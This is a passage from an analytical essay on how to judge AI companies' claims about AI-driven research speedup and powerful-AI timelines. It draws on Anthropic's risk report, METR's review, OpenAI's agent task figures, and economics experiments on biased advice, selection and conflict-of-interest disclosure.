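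In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR also read a private version, which was less definite. The private version's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that a figure above 2 was plausible. Using the private report's numbers, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and METR thought the public version understated the acceleration.

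The factor of 2 matters because it is the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed it.

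Grossman and Milgrom's listeners would read a true but vague statement like "less than 2" in the way least favourable to the speaker. Which reading is least favourable depends on what Anthropic wanted. An investor who suspected it of trying to look fast would have guessed a figure well below 2. A regulator who suspected it of trying to look slow would have guessed one just below 2, which would have been closer to the private figure.

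The August report's description of 1.97 as "less than 2" counts against the view that everything Anthropic publishes is hype. Suppose a company bent on hype would have chosen that wording only 10% of the time, and a cautious company 50% of the time. The wording would then favour caution over hype by a ratio of 5 to 1. But a company that wanted to avoid triggering its own safety rules might have chosen it 60% of the time. The report is therefore evidence against a bias towards hype, but not against other biases.

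### Meeting a threshold by expectation

Five days after METR published, Anthropic told investors in its amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this claim on expected rather than observed progress.

The policy allows the company to announce this milestone before reaching it, because the threshold applies if the company will "observe or expect" a doubling of progress. Zinner explains that this makes sense as a safety rule because test scores show faster progress only after the research behind it has finished, so a company that waits for the scores will take its precautions late. But the rule is a problem for anyone trying to predict a date, because a cautious company should declare the threshold early, when the doubling is still uncertain.

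Outsiders can't check the expected acceleration either. METR saw Anthropic's forecasts for future models but couldn't describe them, and the public has only Anthropic's announcement. At least one independent group has examined the observed acceleration and published an estimate of it.

A model would also reach the policy's threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to this. METR likewise found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers told METR of "signs of life". A report that Anthropic has crossed the threshold therefore does not by itself mean that AI can replace its researchers.

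### OpenAI's own figures

OpenAI has published more detailed numbers about what its agents can do, but it measured them itself. In November 2026 it estimated that in October its agents had completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

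The low figure makes the high one more believable, because a company that only wanted to impress investors could have published the 79% and left out the rest. Publishing a series of figures also makes it harder for OpenAI to excuse later silence, since it can no longer suggest that it has nothing to report. In Dye's model, if listeners' estimate of the chance of a genuine excuse fell from 25% to 4%, the share of results that OpenAI could hide would fall from a third to a sixth. OpenAI has said that the law should require companies to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement. But it has also said that it will balance openness against the need to protect security and proprietary information, which leaves it an excuse for withholding results.

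The percentages are less reliable than they look. For its September figures, OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether agents had succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If it did the same in November, and 30 of every 100 tasks were uncertain, a 46% success rate would mean about 32 successes among the other 70. The true rate for all 100 could then be anywhere between 32% and 62%, depending on how many of the uncertain tasks succeeded.

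Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over. If they stop giving agents work that agents usually get wrong, the success rate rises even though the agents are no better. If they hand over harder problems, the rate understates the improvement. OpenAI said in September that researchers were delegating more demanding work over time, which suggests that the second effect may be larger. An outside evaluator could settle this by giving successive models the same tasks.

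### Whether the checkers can speak freely

The reliability of evidence from inside a company depends on how freely people can report it. METR needs invitations to do this kind of work, and acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. Karpf's worry that evaluators would end up applying for jobs at the companies they evaluate was also plausible. A member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic during the period, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

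METR has nonetheless criticised Anthropic in public. In a review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. It objected, among other things, that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. Anthropic invited METR back three months later. Both the criticism and the invitation are reassuring, but a single renewed invitation doesn't show what would happen after a really damaging finding.

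Employees are more exposed. On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. A week later the three published a letter denying that they had mishandled anything, as Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) recounts.

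OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that advanced AI can still be monitored. The letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, and he believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

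OpenAI has not said publicly what the researchers shared, so outsiders can't tell who is right. A company that gives evaluators access needs rules about what staff may share, and someone may have broken them. OpenAI may also have enforced its rules most strictly against people whose work was inconvenient.

Former colleagues may become more cautious in either case, and the three wrote that this was already happening. Outsiders could then infer less from the fact that no employee has contradicted a company's figures. Suppose that nobody would object to honest figures, and that misleading ones would once have had a 50% chance of drawing an employee's objection within a few months. Hearing no objection would then have been twice as likely if the figures were honest (1 ÷ 0.5 = 2). If fear cuts the chance of an objection to 20%, it is only 1.25 times as likely (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). So even if OpenAI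 had good grounds for the dismissals, its figures may now be a little harder to believe.

### From today's pace to a date

An evaluator with unlimited access could check how well a model performs today and how fast the company is improving it, but not when powerful AI will arrive, because nobody at Anthropic or OpenAI knows the date. At most, the evaluator could confirm that the executives believe the forecast they have announced.

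To get from a measured pace to a date, a listener has to know how much further there is to go:

years left = distance left, in years at the old pace ÷ current pace as a multiple of the old one

The table uses METR's central figure and the two others that it said would not surprise it.

| Distance left at the old pace | Pace of 1.3 | Pace of 2 | Pace of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.5 years | 1 year | 8 months |
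| 4 years | 3.1 years | 2 years | 1.3 years |
| 8 years | 6.2 years | 4 years | 2.7 years |

METR's work helps a listener choose a column but is of little help in choosing the row, which depends on what counts as powerful AI and how hard the remaining problems are. Two people who accept every number in METR's assessment can therefore still disagree by years about when powerful AI will arrive.

The table also assumes the pace stays constant. Suppose four years of work remain at the old pace. If the pace started at twice the old one and kept doubling every year, the job would take about fifteen months. If it stayed at twice the old pace for one year and then fell back, the job would take three years. Mowshowitz sees no clear bottleneck ahead and thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended a trend in Anthropic's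 internal data and projected that AI would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with perhaps nearly full automation by the end of that year. Both extrapolations depend on the trend continuing through the hardest parts of the work.

The choice of measure also matters. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that how much AI speeds up employees' work is one of the best guides to how close full automation is. Its author would radically shorten his timelines if the title's fourfold gain were real, but guesses that the true figure is about 1.55. Anthropic's policy warns that doubling researchers' productivity is different from doubling the pace of progress, so a measure of one cannot be used as a measure of the other.

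OpenAI has promised an automated AI researcher for March 2028, and its task figures don't confirm that date, though they can seem to. Success on tasks of two to four hours rose by 23 percentage points in the seven months from March to October, and at that rate it would reach 100% around March 2028. But success rates usually level off as they approach 100%, and a researcher's job is much longer than four hours. If a project consisted of ten such tasks and failed if any one of them failed, agents that succeeded at 90% of the tasks would complete only 35% of the projects without help. Agents that notice and repair their own mistakes would do better, so a forecaster defending March 2028 needs evidence of how often agents make such repairs.

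## Sincere belief, selection and self-persuasion

Every dated forecast depends partly on the forecaster's judgement. An executive can report his judgement honestly, and even bet on it, but listeners learn little from it if he would have come to the same view had AI been further off.

### Who founds an AI company

People who expect powerful AI soon have more reason to found or join an AI company than people who expect it in the 2050s. Suppose a thousand people could found one. Their estimates of the wait for powerful AI follow a bell curve centered on the true figure, with a standard deviation of five years, so about two thirds are within five years of the truth. Only those who expect to wait less than six years found a company.

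If the true wait is T years, the founders' average estimate is

T − 5 × φ(z)/Φ(z), where z = (6 − T)/5

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of the curve below z, which is also the share of people who become founders. (The curve puts a few estimates below zero. These would belong to people who think powerful AI is already here.)

| True wait | Founders per 1,000 people | Founders' average estimate | Everyone else's average estimate |
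|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 212 | 3.2 years | 11.8 years |
| 20 years | About 3 | 4.5 years | 20.0 years |

When the true wait doubles from ten years to twenty, the founders' average estimate rises by little more than one year. The founders are all sincere, but only people whose honest estimate was six years or less became founders, so listeners never hear a longer estimate from them. The people who stayed out are a little too pessimistic when the true wait is ten years, because the optimists have left their group, but their average still rises by about eight years when the wait doubles.

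AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* applies this argument to an old collection of public forecasts. The median researcher working on AGI expected human-level AI to arrive about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside that subfield did. AI Impacts treats this gap as a rough upper limit on the effect of selection, since the AGI researchers may have known more.

A similar gap exists today and is just as hard to interpret. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasts Mark Zuckerberg's optimism with an expert panel that expected much slower progress. But experts outside the companies have also made forecasting errors. *The case for AGI by 2030* points out that AI experts surveyed in 2023 did not expect AI to manage simple Python programming until 2025, though it could probably already do so at the time of the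 survey.

### Counting the believers

A listener can learn far more about the true wait from the number of founders than from their forecasts. In the example, a ten-year wait produces 83 times as many founders as a twenty-year wait. If 212 of the thousand people have founded companies, the listener can be almost certain that the wait is not twenty years, whatever the founders forecast.

Suppose a listener hears somebody say "three years". If he picked her at random from the thousand, the statement favours a ten-year wait over a twenty-year one by a likelihood ratio of about 121. If he picked her because she runs an AI company, the ratio is only 1.5. The difference, a factor of 83, comes from her having founded a company, which he can't count as evidence if he went looking for a founder. A journalist who interviews founders will find some whether the wait is ten years or twenty.

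Good judgement among the believers strengthens the evidence further. If the thousand people were better forecasters, with a standard deviation of 3 years, a ten-year wait would still produce about 91 founders, but a twenty-year wait would almost certainly produce none. So it matters whether the believers had good records on other questions before they took up this one.

However, the count is only this informative if people make independent mistakes, and AI researchers share much of their evidence. If a shared error made everybody ten years too optimistic, a true wait of twenty years would produce the same 212 founders, with the same average estimate of 3.2 years. People also start AI companies for reasons unrelated to short timelines, such as making money from coding tools. A listener would also have to know how many people considered the question and did not start a company, and nobody keeps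 a list of them.

### Choosing the option that looks best

Selection of this kind can also occur within one person's choices, even without a cutoff. Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, showed that someone who chooses the action that seems most likely to succeed is more likely to pick one he has overestimated than one he has underestimated.

An engineer is choosing between AI, fusion, gene therapy and quantum computing. Suppose each is really ten years from a breakthrough, and her estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5 years. She joins the field that looks nearest. On average she will think its breakthrough is 4.9 years away, although she was not biased toward any field before she chose. The figure would be 7.2 years with only two fields and 2.3 with ten.

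She could correct for this by adding about five years to the lowest estimate. Van den Steen's decision-makers don't make such a correction, because they start with different beliefs and each thinks his own are right. *Good Choice, Bad Judgment* reports four studies in which students and managers also behaved as though unaware of the problem. They were too optimistic about the options they chose, and more so when they had many options, when the options were close in true value, or when the values were highly uncertain, as AI timelines are.

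Van den Steen found that the same mechanism leads people to credit their successes to their own choices and blame their failures on outside causes. In *Skill or Luck?* (2002), an earlier working paper, he argued that these biases make it harder to learn. A founder who misses a date may sincerely blame a shortage of chips and leave the rest of his forecast unchanged.

Investors can make a related mistake when they check a founder's story against past cases. Jehiel (2018), in *Investment strategy and selection bias*, studied investors who look up earlier projects that seemed as promising to them as the new one. They only see results from projects that were carried out, and those had usually impressed another investor for separate reasons. Projects that nobody else liked are missing, so the average return looks too good and investors invest too much.

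### Arguing oneself into a belief

Executives also spend much of their time at work persuading people, and this can change their own beliefs. The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves so they can deceive others more effectively. *Deception and Self-Deception* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2019) tested his idea with 288 people in Munich.

In one experiment, 288 people took a short intelligence test in groups of four. The experimenters then told half of them that they could earn €15 by convincing other participants, who played employers, that they had done well. Before any of these meetings, everyone who had taken the test privately estimated their chance of being in the top two of their group, and could earn money for accuracy. Accurate estimates would have averaged 50%. The actual average was 57.8% among those who knew nothing about the meetings and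 62.0% among those who were about to persuade employers.

That difference of 4.2 percentage points loses statistical significance if one unusually modest participant is left out. But a second experiment with 400 people found a larger difference, 60.8% against 54.4%.

The experimenters tested whether confidence makes people more persuasive by giving the persuaders a hint about their results that was wrong a quarter of the time. This made some people more confident than others purely by luck. Each extra percentage point of private confidence raised the employers' estimates by about 0.3 points, and most of this effect remained after controlling for the number the person claimed out loud. Employers were apparently responding to manner as well as words. If investors do the same, executives who really believe in short timelines will raise more money than those who only pretend to, which makes sincere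 optimists more likely to end up in charge.

People can reach such beliefs by choosing which evidence to look at. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) let participants gather information about their own performance. Those who expected to persuade others searched in ways that produced more flattering feedback. An executive preparing for a funding round might ask staff for the benchmarks that are rising fastest, and be sincerely impressed by them.

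### Debaters who came to believe their side

Laboratory tasks last an hour and involve people with little practice at persuasion. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) instead studied 473 experienced debaters at four international competitions, where they argued 19 motions on subjects such as free movement in the European Union. The organisers assigned sides at random and gave the debaters 15 minutes to prepare. Because the assignment was random, any difference in belief between the two sides must have come from the assignment or from chance.

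Just before each debate, the debaters estimated the probability that certain factual statements were true, again with a prize for accuracy. Each side rated statements that helped its own case about 7 percentage points more likely to be true than the other side did. The debaters also estimated how likely the proposing side was to win most of the parallel debates in other rooms, and these estimates favored their own side by about 6 points. The two sides gave nearly the same amounts to charities connected with the motion, so there was little sign that their values had changed.

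Hearing the other side for an hour did not remove the effect. The gap on facts was still about 5 points, and the gap in confidence had grown to about 8, although neither change was statistically significant. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no clear difference. The gap on facts was less than half as large among more experienced debaters as among the others, but they were just as overconfident about the strength of their side.

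These effects are real but small. A gap of 7 points between two opposed sides means each moved about 3.5 points from neutral. If an executive would otherwise give AGI by 2030 a 40% chance, a shift of that size would raise his estimate to about 44%, far too little to explain why he says 2028 and somebody else says 2045. Years of pitching might have a larger effect than 15 minutes of preparation. Schwardmann and colleagues could follow the debaters only into the next day, when most of the effect on factual beliefs remained.

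Former employees offer a rough test of how far the job creates the belief. Alexander notes that Daniel Kokotajlo still puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. Kokotajlo no longer has OpenAI's products to promote, so his old job probably isn't what sustains the belief. But former employees are still a selected group. Someone who joined because he expected powerful AI soon will probably still expect it after he resigns, and if he then campaigns about the danger, he has a new position to defend.

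Optimism can also be pleasant in itself. *Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) models people who enjoy looking forward to good outcomes but make worse decisions when their beliefs are wrong. A small optimistic bias noticeably increases their pleasure and barely worsens their decisions. For example, if expecting the milestone x years too early adds x units of pleasure but leads to mistakes that take away 0.25x² units, the best bias is two years. The arithmetic is the same as Kartik's for lying costs, except that the executive doesn't know he is exaggerating.

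### Why believers collect more evidence

Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, explain why it can be a mistake for a listener to take advice only from people who start out agreeing with him. In their model, the adviser wants the same thing as the listener but starts with a different opinion. The adviser can work to find verifiable evidence, and then chooses whether to disclose it.

Suppose a listener expects powerful AI in 20 years and plans accordingly. The listener and an adviser each lose the square of the gap, in years, between the listener's plans and the truth. The adviser could do a study that would reveal the true figure. Without the study, an adviser who also expects 20 years, with a standard deviation of 5, expects a loss of 5² = 25. An adviser who expects 10 years, with the same standard deviation, expects a loss of 10² + 5² = 125. The study would remove the loss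 in either case, so the adviser who disagrees expects five times the benefit from doing it.

The drawback is that the adviser may hide what he finds. Suppose each person gives the study the same weight as their starting opinion, and so ends up halfway between the two. If the adviser started at 10 years and the listener at 20, a result of 24 would move the adviser to 17 and the listener to 22. The adviser thinks the listener's present plan of 20 is closer to the truth than 22, so he keeps quiet. A listener who knows this will take silence as a sign of a late result, which gives the adviser another reason to look for evidence worth showing.

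Che and Kartik conclude that a listener does best with an adviser who disagrees with him at least slightly. The listener should also make the decision himself, because an adviser who can decide has nobody to persuade. For timelines, this suggests treating a believer's evidence differently from the date he predicts. People who thought AI was fifty years off would have had less reason to run the tests that produce such evidence. Selection can explain why the head of a laboratory expects AGI by 2028, but it can't explain away a test result that an outsider has checked.

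### Changes tell more than levels

A listener who can't tell how biased an executive is can still learn from how his forecast moves. If

stated date = date the evidence supports − steady bias

then the bias drops out when the listener subtracts one forecast from the next. Suppose an executive always names a date five years too early. He says 2030 when his evidence points to 2035, and 2028 when it points to 2033. A listener who knows nothing about the five years can still see that the evidence has moved by two.

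The comparison has to use calendar dates, because someone who keeps saying "the end of next year", as Musk does, is moving his date back each year.

New evidence gradually corrects the errors that made people founders, so selection doesn't cancel completely. Suppose each founder in the first example receives a second estimate, as accurate as the first and independent of it, and averages the two. If the true wait is ten years, the founders' mean estimate rises from 3.2 years to 6.6. If it is twenty, the mean rises from 4.5 to 12.3. The revisions differ by about 4.4 years between the two cases, while the original estimates differed by only about 1.3.

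Founders' dates should therefore tend to slip as they learn more, and a founder who brings his date forward does the opposite of what selection predicts. Even a steady date may be informative. Amodei's March 2025 forecast pointed to some time between 2027 and 2029, and his June 2026 forecast to 2027 or 2028. Selection could easily explain why he names dates in this range, but not why he didn't push them back after fifteen more months of evidence. Still, his ranges are wide, and a founder who blames every disappointment on outside causes would also keep his date.

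The subtraction fails if the speaker's incentives change between the two forecasts. Suppose an executive's evidence points to 2033 throughout, but he gives a date one year too early in normal times and three years too early before a share sale. His forecast moves from 2032 to 2030, and listeners mistake the change for two years of progress. Self-persuasion can produce the same shift in an honest executive's forecast if he spends the months before the sale pitching to investors. OpenAI and Anthropic both prepared to sell shares in 2026, which makes that year's revisions from their leaders harder to trust. Hassabis changed jobs between his June and October forecasts. He probably had less to promote afterwards, but perhaps also less reason to be cautious.

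Comparing executives with forecasters whose incentives stayed the same can help explain why executives change their timelines. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a panel that answers some questions more than once, including one about AI's impact by 2040 that it first answered in summer 2025. If the panel and the executives shift their forecasts by similar amounts over the same months, new evidence is a more likely explanation than salesmanship, unless the panel shifted because it believed the executives.

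## How speakers and listeners behave in experiments and markets

In theory, speakers convey less information as their bias grows, and listeners who know about the bias correct for it. Experiments and stock-market studies support the prediction about speakers fairly well. The prediction about listeners often fails, usually because they believe too much of what a biased speaker tells them.

### Advice about a secret number

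Researchers can rarely measure a real speaker's bias, but they can set it in a laboratory. Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, had 92 people, mostly students at the University of California, Los Angeles, play a simplified version of Crawford and Sobel's game. In each round, a computer picked 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 and showed it to the speaker, who told the listener what it was, truthfully or not. The listener chose a whole number from 1 to 9 and earned more the closer it was to the truth. The speaker earned most if the listener's choice exceeded the truth by a fixed amount, the bias, which both players knew. Nobody met the same partner twice, so reputations couldn't form.

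With a bias of 0.5, honesty is an equilibrium, because the next number up is 2 higher and claiming it would overshoot what the speaker wants. With a bias of 4, half the range of the numbers, the only equilibrium is babbling. The table shows how closely messages followed the truth and how closely listeners followed the messages, as correlations where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The predictions are for the most informative equilibrium.

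| Bias | Truth and message, predicted | Truth and message, actual | Message and choice, predicted | Message and choice, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.54 |

As predicted, a larger bias made speakers less truthful and listeners less trusting. But at every bias above 0.5, speakers were more truthful and listeners more trusting than the theory allows, a pattern economists call *overcommunication*. The difference in trust at a bias of 1.2 could be due to chance.

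The results at a bias of 4 are detailed enough to calculate likelihood ratios. Speakers said "9" in 83% of rounds when they had seen a 9 and in 51% when they had seen a lower number. Hearing "9" therefore favoured a true 9 by a ratio of about 1.6, compared with 1 if speakers were babbling. Speakers said "1", the number that served them worst, in only 31 of 580 rounds, and hearing it favoured a true 1 by a ratio of about 6.4. That sample is small, but the difference between the two ratios fits the idea that a claim against the speaker's interest deserves more weight.

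Listeners understood that "9" was often an exaggeration. The true number averaged 6.0 when speakers said "9", and listeners chose 6.6 on average, so they made about four fifths of the needed correction. They did worse with "5". Many speakers who had seen a 1 wanted the listener to choose 5, so they said "5". As a result, the true number was lower on average after "5" (3.3) than after "3" (3.8), yet listeners chose slightly higher numbers after "5".

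Because of these mistakes, listeners at a bias of 4 earned an average of 65.8 points a round. They would have earned about 71.6 if they had ignored every message and always chosen 5, even though the messages contained real information. Part of the reason was that listeners disagreed about how to read a message. Some believed it outright and others subtracted the full bias of 4, so the average correction was nearly right, but many individual corrections were far too small or too large.

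Cai and Wang explain the pattern by supposing that people differ in how many steps ahead they reason. The simplest speakers tell the truth, and the simplest listeners believe them. A speaker one step ahead names the number he wants the listener to choose, and a listener one step ahead subtracts the bias. A speaker who expects that subtraction says "9" almost regardless of what he has seen. About three quarters of the players fitted one of these types. If AI executives and their audiences also differ in this way, no single correction will suit every speaker.

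Listeners did not do better with practice. One group of 32 players played 31 rounds at a bias of 4 and saw the true number after each round. Listeners earned 67.8 points a round in the first five rounds and 61.6 in the last six, with no clear trend in between. Overcommunication also persisted in a session where the speaker's information was sometimes wrong, which is closer to an executive's position. But the speaker in that session still saw the correct number at least 90% of the time, and nobody knows the date of AGI that well. The players were also students with a few dollars at stake, and lying in a game may feel different from lying to shareholders.

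### Other laboratories, and more than two players

Overcommunication has appeared since the earliest experiments of this kind. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in *Strategic Information Transmission: A Survey of Experiments and Theoretical Foundations*, describe it as systematic when one speaker talks to one listener, with one exception, an experiment with a market for cheap-talk information. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar behaviour among Taiwanese players. However, Lore and Heydari (2026), in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, cite an experiment in which listeners gave messages too little weight rather than too much.

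In 1999, Robert Forsythe, Russell Lundholm and Thomas Rietz published the experiment closest to a share sale. Sellers knew whether an asset was of low, medium or high quality, and buyers had to bid for it without knowing. Blume, Lai and Lim report that sellers' over-optimistic statements frequently deceived buyers, who often bid more than the asset was worth. Buyers should have ignored what sellers said, because every seller wants a high bid. Talk increased trade, mainly at the buyers' expense.

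In another experiment in the survey, Marta Serra-Garcia, Eric van Damme and Jan Potters gave one player private news that was bad, middling or good for a joint project. When players could send only precise messages, those with middling news often claimed it was good. When they could also be vague, they sent vague messages instead. A vague message therefore tended to mean middling news, but the other players didn't infer this, much as guessers in the experiment on silence guessed too high when numbers were hidden. If executives behave the same way, saying "soon" when they could have named a year may be a sign that the year is not very near.

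A second audience affects speakers' honesty roughly as Farrell and Gibbons predicted. Marco Battaglini and Uliana Makarov had speakers address one or two listeners under several sets of payoffs. Adding a listener made speakers more honest where the theory predicts mutual discipline and less honest where it predicts subversion. This is some reason to take seriously the idea that regulators can keep an executive honest with investors, provided that the executive's incentives are the kind for which the theory predicts discipline rather than subversion.

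Adding a second speaker helps listeners less reliably. In Minozzi and Woon's *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (2016), two speakers with secret biases sent messages to the same listener about a number between −100 and 100. Both exaggerated, and they did so more in later rounds. Listeners still did well by averaging the two reports. Averaging works when the biases point in opposite directions and partly cancel. Averaging the forecasts of Altman, Amodei and Musk would help little if all three want AI to seem near.

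Battaglini's method for getting the full truth from two biased experts had only partial success in an experiment by Emanuel Vespa and Alistair Wilson. It worked reasonably well when each speaker had nothing to gain by lying about one of the two quantities. It failed when the speakers could be honest only about a combination of the two, such as "3 × danger − nearness" in the earlier example, because they exaggerated in whatever direction suited them. A listener can perhaps trust an executive on a subject where he has no stake, but shouldn't rely on such combinations.

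### Announcing the conflict

In Cai and Wang's game, everyone knew the speaker's bias exactly. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked what changes when listeners learn that an adviser has a conflict of interest. They had 147 students estimate the value of six jars of coins. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators read an adviser's suggestion, then saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. They earned more for an accurate guess.

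Some advisers also earned more when their estimator was accurate. Others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In one group with this conflict, a note in large bold type under the suggestion told the estimator about it, and in another group the estimator knew nothing. Cain's dissertation, which has the same main title as the article, gives these averages:

| | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
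|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus the adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration. Suggestions rose by $4.00 and guesses by $1.33, so estimators removed about two thirds of the extra exaggeration and kept the rest. Their errors grew by 30% and their earnings fell by about a fifth, while advisers earned about a quarter more. (The changes in earnings narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.)

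Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why advisers exaggerated more. The strategic reason is that an adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice exaggerates to compensate, like the executive who takes four years off his forecast once listeners start adding two. The moral reason is that an adviser may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both mechanisms in later experiments.

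In the coin-jar experiment, the group that knew about the conflict had the largest individual errors but the most accurate average guess. People tend to underestimate jars of coins, and the exaggerated advice pushed the average closer to the jars' true average value of $18.16. Cain avoided this problem in a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four, and conflicted advisers in the disclosure group had to write out the warning by hand. The average suggestion was about $204,000 with no conflict, $236,000 with a hidden one and $255,000 with a disclosed one. Disclosure led estimators to discount the advice significantly more this time, but its effects on earnings were similar to those in the first experiment.

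A number can also influence someone who distrusts its source. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States. They first saw a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some also read that the suggestion came from someone trying to make them answer too high or too low. Students gave higher answers after high suggestions than after low ones, and the warnings made no significant difference. A reader who doubts an executive's prediction of "the end of next year" may still expect an earlier date than he would have without reading it.

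Anyone who knows that Amodei and Altman run AI companies is already in roughly the position of the estimators who read the note. Reminding listeners that executives have a stake may therefore protect them less than the people giving the reminder suppose. But the evidence on disclosure is mixed. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that feedback, penalties and professional norms softened disclosure's harmful effects in some experiments. They argue that disclosure works best when an experiment makes it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Most AI executives probably believe much of what they forecast, so their listeners are not in that situation.

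Competition among advisers may do more than disclosure to protect listeners from biased advice. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy used coin jars to study advisers who had reputations to protect, and concluded that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Cain and colleagues found in their 2011 article that putting biased and unbiased advice side by side also helps. Listeners can do this with timelines by comparing an executive's date with one from forecasters who have nothing to sell. The comparison makes the gap obvious, although neutral forecasters have also been badly wrong about AI.

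### Analysts with a client to please

Stock analysts resemble AI executives more than students do, because they are experts who make public forecasts for a living and have large sums at stake. An investment bank may employ analysts who advise the public on which shares to buy. The same bank may also earn fees for underwriting, or managing, a company's sale of shares, and that company would like the analysts to recommend them.

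Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, used data from 1990 and 1991 on companies that had recently gone public in the United States. They compared "buy" recommendations from the underwriter's own analysts with those from brokers with no underwriting tie to the company. The underwriters' picks performed worse before the recommendation, when it came out, and afterward.

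Investors' weaker response to the underwriters' advice suggests that they discounted it, but the shares' poor performance afterward suggests that they did not discount it enough. Suppose that a share is typically worth 10% more than its price when an independent analyst recommends buying it, but only 2% more when an underwriter does. If the price rises 5% on the underwriter's recommendation, investors have discounted the 10% gain by half, but the price will still tend to fall by about 3% later.

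This comparison can't show that analysts were lying, because a company preparing to sell shares may choose the bank whose analysts already admire it most. Those analysts would be sincere but still too optimistic on average, as founders of AI companies would be if only optimists became founders. The data also cover only two years and one type of share.

In the 1990s, stock analysts recommended so many shares that investors had reason to give little weight to any one "buy" recommendation. According to Cain, "buy" recommendations outnumbered "sell" recommendations by about 6 to 1 early in the decade and by 50 to 1 at its end. Less than a month before Enron filed for bankruptcy, 11 of the 16 analysts who followed it still rated it a "buy" or "strong buy".

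Ulrike Malmendier and Devin Shanthikumar found in a 2007 study that large investors discounted analysts' stock recommendations, while small investors took them literally. They used records of trades on the New York Stock Exchange, treating trades below $20,000 as mostly made by small investors and trades above $50,000 as mostly made by large ones, such as pension funds. Small investors bought after a "strong buy" or a "buy" and did nothing after a "hold". Large investors bought after a "strong buy", did nothing after a "buy" and sold after a "hold", in effect marking every recommendation down by one step. They discounted further when the analyst's bank had underwritten the shares.

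Trade size is an imperfect guide to who made the trade, since a fund can split a big order into small ones. The pattern also doesn't prove that small investors were naive. Some may have known about the conflict in general but found it too much trouble to look up who had underwritten what. The practical result would be similar for timelines, because readers who see a date in a headline seldom look into the speaker's finances either.

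In 2014 the same two economists published a way to distinguish sincere optimism from salesmanship among stock analysts, who both recommend shares and forecast companies' earnings. An analyst who sincerely overrates a company should be too optimistic in both. But analysts whose banks had underwritten a company's shares tended to issue more positive recommendations than other analysts, while their earnings forecasts were no more optimistic and, if anything, less so. Sincere optimism can't easily explain that difference. Small investors act on recommendations, while professionals pay more attention to earnings forecasts, which anyone can check against the company's results within months. A company's managers may also prefer low forecasts because they are easier to beat.

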